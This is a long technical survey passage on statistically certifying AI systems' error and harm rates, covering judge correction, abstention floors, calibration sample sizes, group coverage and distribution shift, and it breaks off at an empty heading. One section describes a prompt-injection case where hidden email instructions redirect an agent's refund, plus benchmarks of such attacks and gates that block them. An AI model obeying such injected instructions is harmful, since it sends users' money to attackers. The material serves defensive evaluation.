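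A small set of trusted labels can correct for a judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use it to estimate how often the judge marks wrong answers as wrong (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it marks right answers as wrong (the false positive rate, FPR). A system whose true failure rate is α then has an apparent failure rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

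If the company's judge catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly marks 3% of right ones, a 10% limit on wrong answers becomes an 11.7% limit on answers the judge marks wrong. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error, including the error in the two estimated rates. With 500 answers marked by employees, another 10,000 marked by the judge and a 5% chance of false certification, the judge must mark less than about 10.2% of answers wrong, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 8.3%.

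That is a small gain, because the company could certify the system from the employees' 500 labels alone if they showed a failure rate below about 7.8%. If the judge marked 10% of right answers as wrong, that limit would drop to 7.1%, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates on only 500 cases. If the company knew those rates exactly, it could use the judge with 3% false alarms to certify a system with a true failure rate of about 9.4%.

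In tests on toxic comments and harmful replies, the method kept false certifications near the intended 5%. It handles only pass-or-fail losses and relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee isn't exact for small samples. It also certifies a fixed system and doesn't choose a threshold. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) extends the risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues. It tunes a threshold on a large set of machine-labeled cases, then uses a few true labels to correct for errors in the machine labels.

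## When is a risk limit out of reach?

A controller can meet any risk limit by handing every question to an employee. A limit is out of reach if that is the only way to meet it, or if meeting it leaves the controller so few questions to answer that it isn't worth running. One cause is a model that makes too many mistakes, which extra calibration data won't fix. The other is a calibration set too small to show that mistakes are rare, and a better model won't help with that.

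### When the model makes too many mistakes

Suppose the assistant would get 24% of questions wrong if it answered all of them, and the owner wants at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, 240 would get a wrong answer. To meet the limit, the controller has to withhold about 156 answers, all of them wrong, which leaves 84 wrong answers among 844, or about 10%. Withholding only 140 wrong answers would leave 100 among 860, or 11.6%.

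The same count works for any loss. Let μ be the model's risk when it answers everything, M the largest possible loss and p the share of cases the system answers. If the answered cases meet the limit, they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld cases contribute at most M(1 − p). So

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and rearranging gives the smallest possible share of abstentions:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

With μ = 0.24, α = 0.10 and M = 1, this is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calls it the abstention floor and takes these figures from a model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in news articles. The derivation doesn't involve the score, the calibration data or the statistical method, so no improvement in any of them can bring abstention below the floor. (A limit on the joint error has a slightly lower floor, (μ − α)/M, which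 is 14% here.)

The controller reaches the floor only if every case it withholds has the maximum loss M. This requires a score that ranks cases perfectly and enough maximum-loss cases to fill the withheld share. With a 0/1 loss there are always enough, but with a graded loss there may not be. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.5 and the floor for a limit of 0.25 is one third. Even with a perfect score, the controller would have to withhold half the cases.

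With a real score, the controller also withholds some right answers, and those abstentions remove no errors. If a share w of the withheld answers is wrong, the controller has to withhold (μ − α)/(w − α) of all cases. In the example, that is 35% if half the withheld answers are wrong and 70% if 30% are. If the score is pure noise, 24% of the withheld answers are wrong, the same share as among the rest, and the controller has to withhold everything.

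The owner can estimate the floor from a sample of marked answers before calibrating. If 24% of 1,000 marked answers are wrong, the estimated floor is 15.6%. With Kotte's correction for sampling error, the floor is at least 11.3% with 95% confidence.

### Three bounds on 716 configurations

Kotte tested how often certification succeeds in practice, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. Three datasets involved finding names in text, two contained general-knowledge questions, two contained exam questions, and one involved extracting data into JSON, a structured text format. Kotte used up to six scores for each model and dataset, giving 179 combinations of model, dataset and score. Each was tested with limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the average loss among answered cases, for a total of 716 configurations. Calibration used 60% of each dataset, and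 δ was 0.10.

The study counted a configuration as certified if the search found a threshold at which the upper confidence bound on that loss was within the limit. It compared three such bounds.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) to the average loss, where m is the number of answered calibration cases. The margin is wide enough for the most scattered losses possible, so the bound requires more data than necessary when nearly all losses are close to zero.

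The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance of the losses and uses a smaller margin when that variance is low. Because the variance is only estimated, the bound adds a term of 7·log(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)), which shrinks quickly as m grows but is large for small samples.

The betting bound treats certification as a gamble against the claim that the risk is at or above the limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each calibration case before seeing its loss r. Each bet multiplies the money by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier cases. The money grows when the loss is below α and shrinks when it is above. If the claim is true, no bet makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10. A tenfold gain therefore certifies the threshold at δ = 0.10.

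When no calibration case has a loss, the methods differ widely in how many cases they need. To certify a 5% limit at δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 cases, empirical Bernstein needs 141, Kotte's betting bound needs 95, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value from Learn then Test needs 45.

Across the four strict limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Each bound certified everything that the previous one did. None of the certified configurations exceeded its limit on the test data. Kotte then tried looser limits on the same 179 combinations:

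| Bound | JSON, 5–20% limits (of 88) | Other tasks, 5–20% limits (of 628) | All tasks, 30% limit (of 179) | All tasks, 40% limit (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 47 | 4 | 42 | 57 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 65 | 7 | 35 | 48 |
| Betting | 72 | 8 | 41 | 55 |

Nearly all the successes at strict limits came from JSON extraction, where the models' average risk was 3.3%. The floor was therefore usually zero, and the system could often answer everything. Kotte notes that the documents followed templates, which may have made the task unusually easy.

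On the other seven datasets, the average floor at a 10% limit ranged from 26% for humanities exam questions to 78% for NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The models got about 80% of the NQ Open questions wrong, and no bound certified anything there, even at a 20% limit. At that limit, the models could still answer about a quarter of the questions without going below the floor, so the floor can't be the whole explanation, although Kotte attributes the failure to it. A perfect score would have picked out the fifth of the questions that the models got right. The available scores ranked answers less well, even agreement between samples, which was the best score on most datasets.

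The search rule probably lowered the counts too. It stopped at the first failure, like the fixed sequences in Learn then Test, and its first threshold could leave as few as 20 answered calibration cases. Hoeffding's bound needs at least 150 to guarantee a 10% limit, even if none of them has any loss.

At looser limits, Hoeffding's bound overtook empirical Bernstein. The configurations that became certifiable had many wrong answers among many right ones, so their losses varied a lot and there was little for Bernstein to save. In one case at a 30% limit, a model answered 222 calibration questions and got 21.6% of them wrong. Hoeffding's upper bound was 29.8%, just inside the limit. Bernstein's was 31.6%, of which 3.2 points came from the extra charge. (With fewer than 35 answered cases, that charge alone makes Bernstein the looser bound.)

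An owner doesn't have to choose between these three, because the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value certified 94 configurations at the strict limits, including all those the others certified. Kotte left it out of the main comparison because it uses more of the allowed failure probability. Over five random splits, 6 of its 479 certified configurations exceeded their limits on the test data, still far below the permitted 10%.

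A better model helps much more than a better bound, which makes only a marginal difference. The 72-billion-parameter model, which had a 24% risk on names in the news, got a certificate at a 25% limit with the betting bound, and at a 30% limit it could answer every case. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones should have lower floors on the same tasks.

### When the calibration set is too small

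JSON extraction also shows the second obstacle. At a 5% limit, Hoeffding's bound certified none of the JSON configurations, although the average risk was 3.3%. There were 360 calibration cases, but at this limit the bound needs 600 even with no losses.

Conformal risk control has a smaller minimum. With B = 1 and no failures, its rule reduces to 1/(n+1) ≤ α, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 999 cases. If the owner instead wants 95% confidence in the particular system in use, a system with a failure rate of exactly α must have at most a 5% chance of passing n independent cases without a failure. This means (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives roughly n ≥ 3/α:

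| Risk limit | Conformal risk control, no failures | 95% confidence, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These are best cases. A single failure raises the requirement for 95% confidence at a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to about 4,740.

Few safety tests are this large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight suites of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful replies, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A model that passes all 2,100 could still have a harm rate as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. For a typical suite of 520 prompts, the figure is about 0.6%.

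Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change our beliefs about a model's safety. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and a model with half that harm rate has a 7% chance, so a clean result is good evidence for the safer model. At harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the models. Kaur concludes that existing suites are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

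### Severe harms that the data seldom contain

Suppose 1 in every 10,000 of the assistant's answers contains advice that wipes a customer's data, and the company calibrates on 999 questions. There is a 90% chance that the calibration set contains no such answer. In that case, the assistant can answer everything under a limit of 1 in 1,000 but must hand over everything under a limit of 1 in 1,001. The score affects neither decision, because without harmful answers in the calibration set, the company can't tell which scores are dangerous.

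The guarantee for the 1 in 1,000 limit is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 10,000. But the controller does nothing to lower that rate, and about 100 in a million customers would still lose their data.

Giving severe harms a larger loss doesn't solve the shortage. If the owner counts wiped data as 100 times as bad as an ordinary wrong answer and keeps the limit α at 0.05, then B, the largest possible loss, is 100. Conformal risk control then needs B/α − 1 cases, or 1,999, before the assistant can answer anything.

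A more promising approach is to collect harmful cases deliberately and limit the share of them that the controller misses. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful and the controller misses at most 5% of those, at most 1 in 20,000 proposed actions is a harmful one that gets through. Calibrating this way takes at least 19 harmful examples, while certifying a limit of 1 in 20,000 directly on ordinary traffic takes at least 19,999 cases. But the company has to assume that its collected examples resemble the harms it will encounter, and it has to know roughly how common those harms are.

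Conformal calibration for a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 malicious examples, and even that many can be hard to find. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied gates that block an agent's action if a judge gives it a high enough risk score. Twenty-three judges scored 97 harmless tasks and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Ray repeatedly calibrated the gates on half the examples, which included only 17 or 18 malicious ones, so all 23 gates had to block everything.

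At a 10% limit there were barely enough examples. The rule had to set the threshold at the lowest score of any malicious calibration example, so a single innocent-looking one could lower it sharply. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

A better judge doesn't remove the minimum. In a separate test on 60 tool calls, Ray used a judge that ranked a harmful call above a harmless one 99.8% of the time. It still blocked everything at a 5% limit, but at 10% it blocked only 4% of the harmless calls. So at 5% the shortage of harmful examples was the whole problem, and at 10% the quality of the judge made the difference. (The AgentDojo items were bare instructions without the context a deployed judge would see, so the 78% says little about real agents.)

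Runs with many steps make the shortage worse if the company calibrates each step separately. Splitting a 5% limit equally across a run of 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 harmful examples. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs avoids this split, so the minimum falls back to 19 runs.

### Repeated attempts and unseen failures

A low risk per attempt may not be enough if an agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. A tester starts the agent at each step ten times, and the agent fails every time. The question is how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

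The number of attempts the test covers depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the test covers at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same test covers only 10. Both figures assume that the agent never does better at a step in deployment than in the tests, whatever it has learned along the way, and the test results can't confirm this.

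Some failures will also be of a kind nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* (title shortened) deals with this problem.

The procedure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) runs a system on independent inputs and tracks the probability that it will fail in a way testers have not yet seen. The tester needs one function that detects a failure and another that checks whether its type is new.

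Neither function helps if the tests never include the conditions that cause the harm. Suppose harm occurs only in contexts that make up a share ε of the test cases, so that m tests contain mε of them on average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when mε is around 1 or less, testers who see only outputs can't reliably estimate the risk. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't solve this problem, but examining the model's internals can.

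### Certifying a model or the process that produced it

All these calculations concern one finished system. A supplier might want to make a broader claim, for example that its way of training support assistants produces models with an average error rate below 10%. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves that black-box testing can't establish such a claim without a great deal of data. Here the black box is the training procedure. The tester may run it any number of times, on real or invented data, but can't analyse how it works.

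Suppose each training run uses n labelled cases and the tester has N in total. Consider any test that wrongly certifies a bad procedure with probability at most δ, whatever the procedure and the data. If the procedure's true average risk is R, below the limit α, the test certifies it with probability at most about

δ · (1 + (α − R)/(R_max − α))^(N/n),

where R_max is the highest risk that any model could have on these data. (The exact formula includes a small correction that disappears as N grows.)

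Suppose a training run uses 10,000 cases, the supplier has 30,000, the risk limit is 10%, δ is 5% and R_max is 1. Even if every run produces a perfect model, the chance of certifying the procedure is at most 6.9%. A test that ignored the data and certified at random would have a 5% chance. Under the formula, reliable certification is impossible until the supplier has about 284,000 cases, roughly 28 times as many as one run uses.

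The arithmetic is the same as for rare harms, with training runs in place of cases. A simple test splits the data into batches, trains a model on all but one case in each batch and checks it on the case left out. At 95% confidence and a 10% limit, it needs 29 batches without an error. Luo and Barber show that this test is close to the best possible for a 0/1 loss when n and N are large and R_max is near 1, even though each batch provides only one check.

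A training procedure is stable if removing one training case barely changes the resulting model's losses. Stability doesn't make a procedure easier to evaluate unless it is so stable that all its models perform almost identically. Comparing two training procedures is just as hard as evaluating one. If losses have no upper bound, no valid test does better than certifying at random, because a rare enormous loss could raise the average above any limit without appearing in the data.

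A risk controller avoids this difficulty because the company calibrates it for one fixed model and recalibrates it when the model changes. Each calibration requires only held-out cases.

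## For whom does the guarantee hold?

The limits in the previous sections apply to an average over all cases, and an average can hide a group that the system fails completely. Suppose the software company quotes each customer an interval for the repair time and promises that 90% of these intervals will contain the true time. One customer in 20 runs an old version of the product. Its repairs take days instead of minutes, so the interval is never right. If the intervals are right for 95% of the other customers, overall coverage is

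0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%,

and the company has kept its promise. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor's predictions of how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25.

The calibration set includes the customers with the old version and their misses count, but those misses use up only half of the 10% allowance, so this doesn't count as a fault in calibration.

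### Case, group and calibration set

A conditional guarantee fixes something that the marginal guarantee averages over. It could fix the calibration set:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α.

Guarantees with a failure probability δ have to hold for nearly all calibration sets. According to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the coverage that one calibration set produces follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), if cases are independent, scores don't tie and α(n + 1) is a whole number. A larger calibration set narrows this distribution. With a million marked cases, overall coverage would be almost exactly 90%, but coverage for the customers with the old version would still be 0%.

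What each customer would like is a guarantee for their own case:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Between this and the marginal guarantee lies coverage for a group G, such as everyone with the old version:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

A group can also depend on the true answer, for example all repairs that really take more than a day. The limit on the share of harmful actions that a gate misses was a guarantee of this sort, since "harmful" is the true label of the action. (Guarantees for a case or a group usually still average over calibration sets.)

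### Why no method can cover every single case

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee case-by-case coverage without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result for continuous features, where no exact value of x has a positive probability. If a method achieves case-by-case coverage for every possible distribution, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x. This holds even for well-behaved distributions, because the method can't distinguish them from strange ones.

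The textbook's proof compares the real world with a second one, which is identical except that one case in a million has the exact features x and an absurd repair time, say 300 days. Every customer with features x waits 300 days in the second world, so the method's set for x must include 300 days with probability at least 90%. But about 99.9% of the time, 999 calibration cases from the second world contain none of the added ones and look just like data from the real world. So in the real world, too, the set for x must include 300 days with probability at least 89.9%. Making the added cases rarer closes the remaining gap to 90%.

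The same is true of any other case and answer. The method can therefore do no better than one that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10% of the time.

Text questions aren't continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the argument still works if each question is rare. Suppose one question makes up 1 in 100,000 of the company's traffic. A calibration set of 500 has at most a 0.5% chance of containing it, so the data almost never show whether the assistant gets it right. If the owner wanted a joint error of at most 5% on each question, whatever the distribution, the assistant could answer this one at most 5.5% of the time.

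Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the theorem from a 1955 result in testing theory. They treat a prediction set as the list of answers that a test fails to reject. For each candidate answer, the test checks whether the new case, paired with that answer, is consistent with the calibration data. Coverage of 90% means the test rejects the true answer at most 10% of the time. The set is small if the test has high power, meaning it often rejects wrong answers.

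A test that is valid case by case has to allow for every possible relation between cases and answers, including one in which the answer at this exact x is drawn uniformly at random from all possible answers. The calibration data contain no other case at x, so they can't rule this out. The test may therefore reject a randomly drawn answer at most 10% of the time. If the company sorts complaints into twelve kinds of fault, the average set has at least 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 labels. Returning all twelve labels 90% of the time and no labels otherwise gives the same average.

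Assumptions about the data can make case-by-case coverage possible. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the standard interval from linear regression has it if the answer depends linearly on the features and the noise is normal with constant variance, but few people would assume that about a language model's mistakes.

### Every group above a minimum size

One could ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, rather than in every single case. Barber and colleagues show that aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is an easy way to get this. At most 5 in 1,000 customers are then missed, and even if all five belong to the same group of 100, that group has 95% coverage. In general, an overall miss rate of at most αq ensures a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up a share q or more of the population.

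With continuous features, no distribution-free method can give meaningfully shorter intervals on average than this. The requirement covers every conceivable group, including one made up of exactly the customers whose intervals will fail, and the data can't rule out that some pattern in the features identifies them. So the company would need at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19, and its intervals would have to be wide enough to cover all but the most extreme half a per cent of repairs.

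To do better, the owner has to restrict the groups. Barber and colleagues consider, for instance, only groups of patients who are similar to one another. How much a restriction helps depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can split up in every possible way. If it is at least about twice the number of calibration cases, the restriction may not help. If it is far below qn/log²n, their adapted method returns intervals close to the best of their type. For groups that are balls in a space of ten features, the VC dimension is 11. With 10,000 cases and q = 0.1, qn/log²n is only about 12, which suggests that even this modest collection needs a lot of data. This is a rough guide, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified.

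### A separate threshold for each known group

If the groups are known in advance and don't overlap, the company can calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. This works because exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the usual proof applies to each group. Calibrating by group also works for conformal risk control, with any loss that never increases as the system is made more cautious.

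Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data. Of 500 marked cases chosen at random, about 25 will involve the old version. With a 10% limit, the threshold for that group is the 24th smallest of 25 scores. Coverage averages 92%, but it typically varies by about 5 percentage points from one calibration set to another. At a 3% limit the group would need 33 cases, and with only 25 its intervals would be infinitely wide. The company can avoid this by marking extra cases from the small group, and the guarantee still holds as long as it picks them at random within the group.

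Finer divisions quickly leave too few cases in each group. Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 groups, which average fewer than 16 cases each, but a 5% limit needs at least 19 per group.

Groups with the same error limit can also get unequal service. Suppose the assistant would get 30% of questions about the old version wrong and 9% of the others. To keep the joint error at 5% in both groups, the controller has to hand over at least 25% of the questions about the old version but might need to hand over only 4% of the others.

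### Overlapping groups and weightings

A customer may be new, have the old version and write in Portuguese, all at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, cover such overlapping groups by letting the threshold vary from case to case. Each group has its own coefficient, and the threshold for a case is the sum of the coefficients of its groups. To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the set, the method does the following:

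1. It adds the new case to the calibration set, with the score it would have if the candidate were the true answer.
2. It fits the coefficients to all n + 1 cases by quantile regression, which looks for a threshold that a share 1 − α of scores stay below.
3. It keeps the candidate if its score is at or below the fitted threshold.

Apart from scores that land exactly on the best-fitting threshold, a share 1 − α of the scores in every group lie below it, because otherwise changing that group's coefficient would improve the fit. The new case was part of the fit and is exchangeable with the others, so its chance of being covered is at least 1 − α whichever group it comes from. An earlier method left the new case out of the fit, and in simulations its coverage fell noticeably short when there were only 10 or 20 cases per coefficient.

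For independent cases and scores without ties, coverage in a group exceeds its target by at most

(number of groups)/((n + 1) · (share of cases in the group)).

With ten groups and 999 cases, this limit is 20 percentage points for a group with a 5% share. That has no effect when the target is 90%, because the result can be at most 10 points above the target. With 9,999 cases the limit is 2 points. A randomised version of the method meets the target exactly.

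The same approach covers weightings, in which some cases count more than others. If the company gives more weight to customers with longer questions, coverage holds for a population tilted towards long questions. But if the regression has more coefficients than there are calibration cases, it can fit every score perfectly, and the sets then include everything. For richer collections of weightings, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the threshold smooth. Coverage may then miss its target, by an amount the method estimates.

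*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends these guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, and *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) extends them from coverage to risk control.

### Limiting how uneven coverage can be

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) treats the miss rate as a function that varies across cases, averages it over neighbourhoods of similar cases, and limits the size of the resulting function rather than requiring a fixed limit in each group. In the main version, the root mean square of the local miss rates has to stay within α. Squaring gives extra weight to neighbourhoods with high miss rates.

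In the company's example, 5% of customers have a miss rate of 100% and the rest have 5%. If neighbourhoods don't mix the two, the ordinary average is 9.75%, but the root mean square is

√(0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 0.05²) = 22.9%,

far above a 10% limit. If everyone had a miss rate of 10%, both numbers would be 10%. An ordinary average of 10% allows up to a fifth of neighbourhoods to have miss rates of 50% or more, while a root mean square of 10% allows at most 4%.

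The guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no assumptions about the distribution. However, it can't be used to identify which neighbourhoods have high miss rates, and the miss rate within a neighbourhood is still an average. How much larger the prediction sets must be depends on the score. Lee and Ren got sets similar in size to those from ordinary conformal prediction when that method already covered cases evenly, but the sets have to be larger when its coverage is uneven.

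### Recipients, credentials and message bodies

Separate limits make sense for the arguments of a tool call. Suppose the company's agent reads a customer's email that contains hidden instructions to send the refund to someone else's account. The email's text may legitimately influence the agent's reply, but it should never determine who gets the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* counts a failure when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the controller lets the change through.

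Suppose the agent fills in 10,000 arguments, of which 500 are recipients. An overall failure rate of 1% allows 100 failures. If all 100 are in recipient arguments, the failure rate among recipients is 100/500, or 20%. In general, an overall limit of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of the arguments.

This worst case occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. A controller with a 10% failure limit across all arguments had an overall failure rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every attacked argument that determined where an action went.

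A controller calibrated only on the overall failure rate could guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% among recipients by using a stricter limit. The overall rate doesn't show whether failures are in recipients or in message bodies, so the limit has to allow for all of them being in recipients. That means keeping the overall rate to 1% × 5% = 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration cases and blocks many harmless arguments.

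*Beyond Aggregate Risk* instead runs conformal risk control separately for each role. Its score is the argument's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request, so it needs no access to the model's internals. When the score is too high, the controller restores a trusted value if there is one and otherwise blocks the call or passes it to someone else.

Some argument roles are too rare to get their own guarantee. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 "target" arguments (recipients, accounts and the like) for each model, which is enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, and for some models, some splits had none. The method therefore pools credentials with targets and commands and guarantees 1% for the pool. This leaves a smaller version of the original problem, because if credentials were 5% of the pool, a fifth of them could fail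 without breaking the guarantee. No credentials failed in the tests, but all six models together produced only about 91, and certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300.

The failure rate for recipients is also an average over all recipients, including those that nobody attacked. If attackers target 1 recipient in 200, a controller that lets every attack through has a failure rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit. The benchmarks don't show this because 85–94% of their target arguments are attacked. An owner who wants to stop 99% of attacks has to calibrate on attacked recipients only.

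The method was safe but expensive in tests on recorded runs:

| Defence | Attacks that changed a high-risk argument | Tasks completed, blocking calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for all roles | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| A threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

It also blocked or changed 30.6% of the harmless arguments. A fixed threshold modelled on an earlier defence, PACT, let 2.1% of attacks through and blocked or changed only 6.6% of harmless arguments, but it carries no guarantee. The 30.6% rate is partly due to the score, which ranks an attacked target above a harmless one only 71% of the time.

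The main experiments count each argument as a separate case instead of using one loss per run, so the confidence statements hold only if arguments in the same role are independent.

### A tree of groups for a language model

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange questions in a tree, with all questions at the root, subjects below it, and easy, medium and hard questions within each subject. Every node with at least 30 calibration questions gets its own threshold, which has to keep an upper confidence bound on the error among answered cases within 10%. The total failure probability is 5%, divided equally among the nodes. A new question goes to its most specific node first. If that node has no certified threshold, or the question's score doesn't pass it, the question moves up to the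 next node. The model abstains if no node accepts the question.

Thirty questions are not enough at these settings. With five nodes, each has a failure probability of 1%, and certifying a 10% limit then requires 44 answered questions with no errors. Fifteen nodes require 55.

They tested three small open models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, over 500 random splits:

| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, tree | Splits over the limit, one threshold | Splits over the limit, tree |
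|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

So the tree's share of answered questions was 21 to 37 percentage points lower. For Qwen3-4B, about 11 of the 37 points came from dividing the failure probability among the nodes. On these splits, the single threshold exceeded the limit in its worst group by only 0.1 points on average, but it broke the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed between calibration and testing.

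Salem and colleagues attribute the 9–11% in the table to the small calibration set, but an exact binomial bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely explanation is that the search tries 100 thresholds and takes the most lenient one that passes, which a separate bound at each threshold doesn't justify. The test halves are also small enough to add noise. The tree uses the same search at every node, so its formal guarantee has the same gap, even though its measured results were good.

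The tree limits the error among the questions that each node itself answers, which also isn't quite a guarantee for each group. If no threshold can be certified for a subject's hard questions, they move up to the node for the whole subject, where their errors are again averaged with those on easier questions.

The score in these tests came from the model's probabilities for the answer options, and the same score determined which questions counted as hard. A company with black-box access could instead use the share of replies that agree. The approach also needs a sufficiently accurate model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with ten options each, these small models had to abstain on almost every question at the 10% limit.

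## What breaks when deployment differs from calibration?

The customers with the old version lost out even though calibration and deployment cases came from the same distribution. If the two distributions differ, the overall average can exceed its limit too. Suppose the company calibrated its assistant in January with a 5% limit on the joint error, and still uses the same threshold in June. Any of four things may have changed since:

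| What changed | Example | Can an outsider see it without marked answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More customers ask about refunds | Yes, by comparing old and new questions |
| The right answers | The refund period falls from 30 days to 14 | No |
| The model | The provider replaces the model behind the API | Usually, by resending the same prompts |
| The context | The prompt now includes messages from other agents | Only if the outsider can read the whole prompt |

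In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. If only the right answers change, the traffic looks the same as before. For example, when a company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same questions and the assistant still replies "30 days". Someone has to compare the replies with the new policy to find the mistake.

The context is everything in the prompt besides the question. The company can read what it puts there, but if the provider edits its own hidden instructions, the company can notice only that the model has started to behave differently.

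Measuring the harm from a detected change also requires answers marked right or wrong, since a new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one.

### How far the risk can move

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. For a loss between 0 and B,

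|risk after the change − risk before| ≤ B · d.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves a slightly more general version. If d is 0.10, January and June cases can be paired so that 90% of the pairs are identical. In the remaining pairs, the loss can rise from 0 to 1 at worst, which adds 10 percentage points, so a risk limited to 5% before the change can reach 15% after it. This argument holds for any threshold that the company chose without looking at the new case, so the same increase applies to guarantees that hold on average and to those with a failure probability δ.

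The increase is the same whatever the original limit, so it is proportionally larger when the limit is strict. With d = 0.01, a 5% limit becomes 6%, but a 0.1% limit becomes 1.1%, eleven times the original.

The actual increase is often much smaller than the bound allows. Suppose questions about the old version rise from 5% of the traffic to 20%, and the assistant's joint error is 24% on those questions and 4% on the rest. The overall joint error rises from 5% to 8%. The distance is 0.15, so the bound allows a joint error of up to 20%.

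It can also help to measure the distance between losses instead of whole cases, as *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses. If every customer started to open with a new greeting, no June question would match a January one, so the distance between the questions would be 1. But if the greeting affects neither the answers nor the scores, the losses have the same distribution as before and the risk hasn't changed.

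### Why the company can't just measure d

The company can't tell from a January calibration set what has changed by June. It can add June's questions without paying anyone to mark them, but the questions alone don't show whether the right answers have changed.

Even the distance d between the two sets of questions is hard to estimate. Two samples of 500 questions from the same customers will probably share almost no sentences, so comparing them directly gives a distance near 1 even if nothing has changed. The company could instead train a classifier to tell January's questions from June's. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, so 60% accuracy on fresh questions implies that d is at least about 0.20. However, the company needs an upper bound on d, and this method gives only a lower bound.

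Opoku and Banahene, whose method for agents includes an adjustment for drift, write that no method can certify the same risk after drift without an assumption linking old and new data. They assume that runs with similar features have similar risk. The limit on risk then grows by a constant L times the distance between the old and new runs. They estimate L and the distance from data and treat the resulting margin as something to report, not as a certificate. If the margin is large, they advise abstaining more or collecting new calibration runs.

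### Giving some cases more weight

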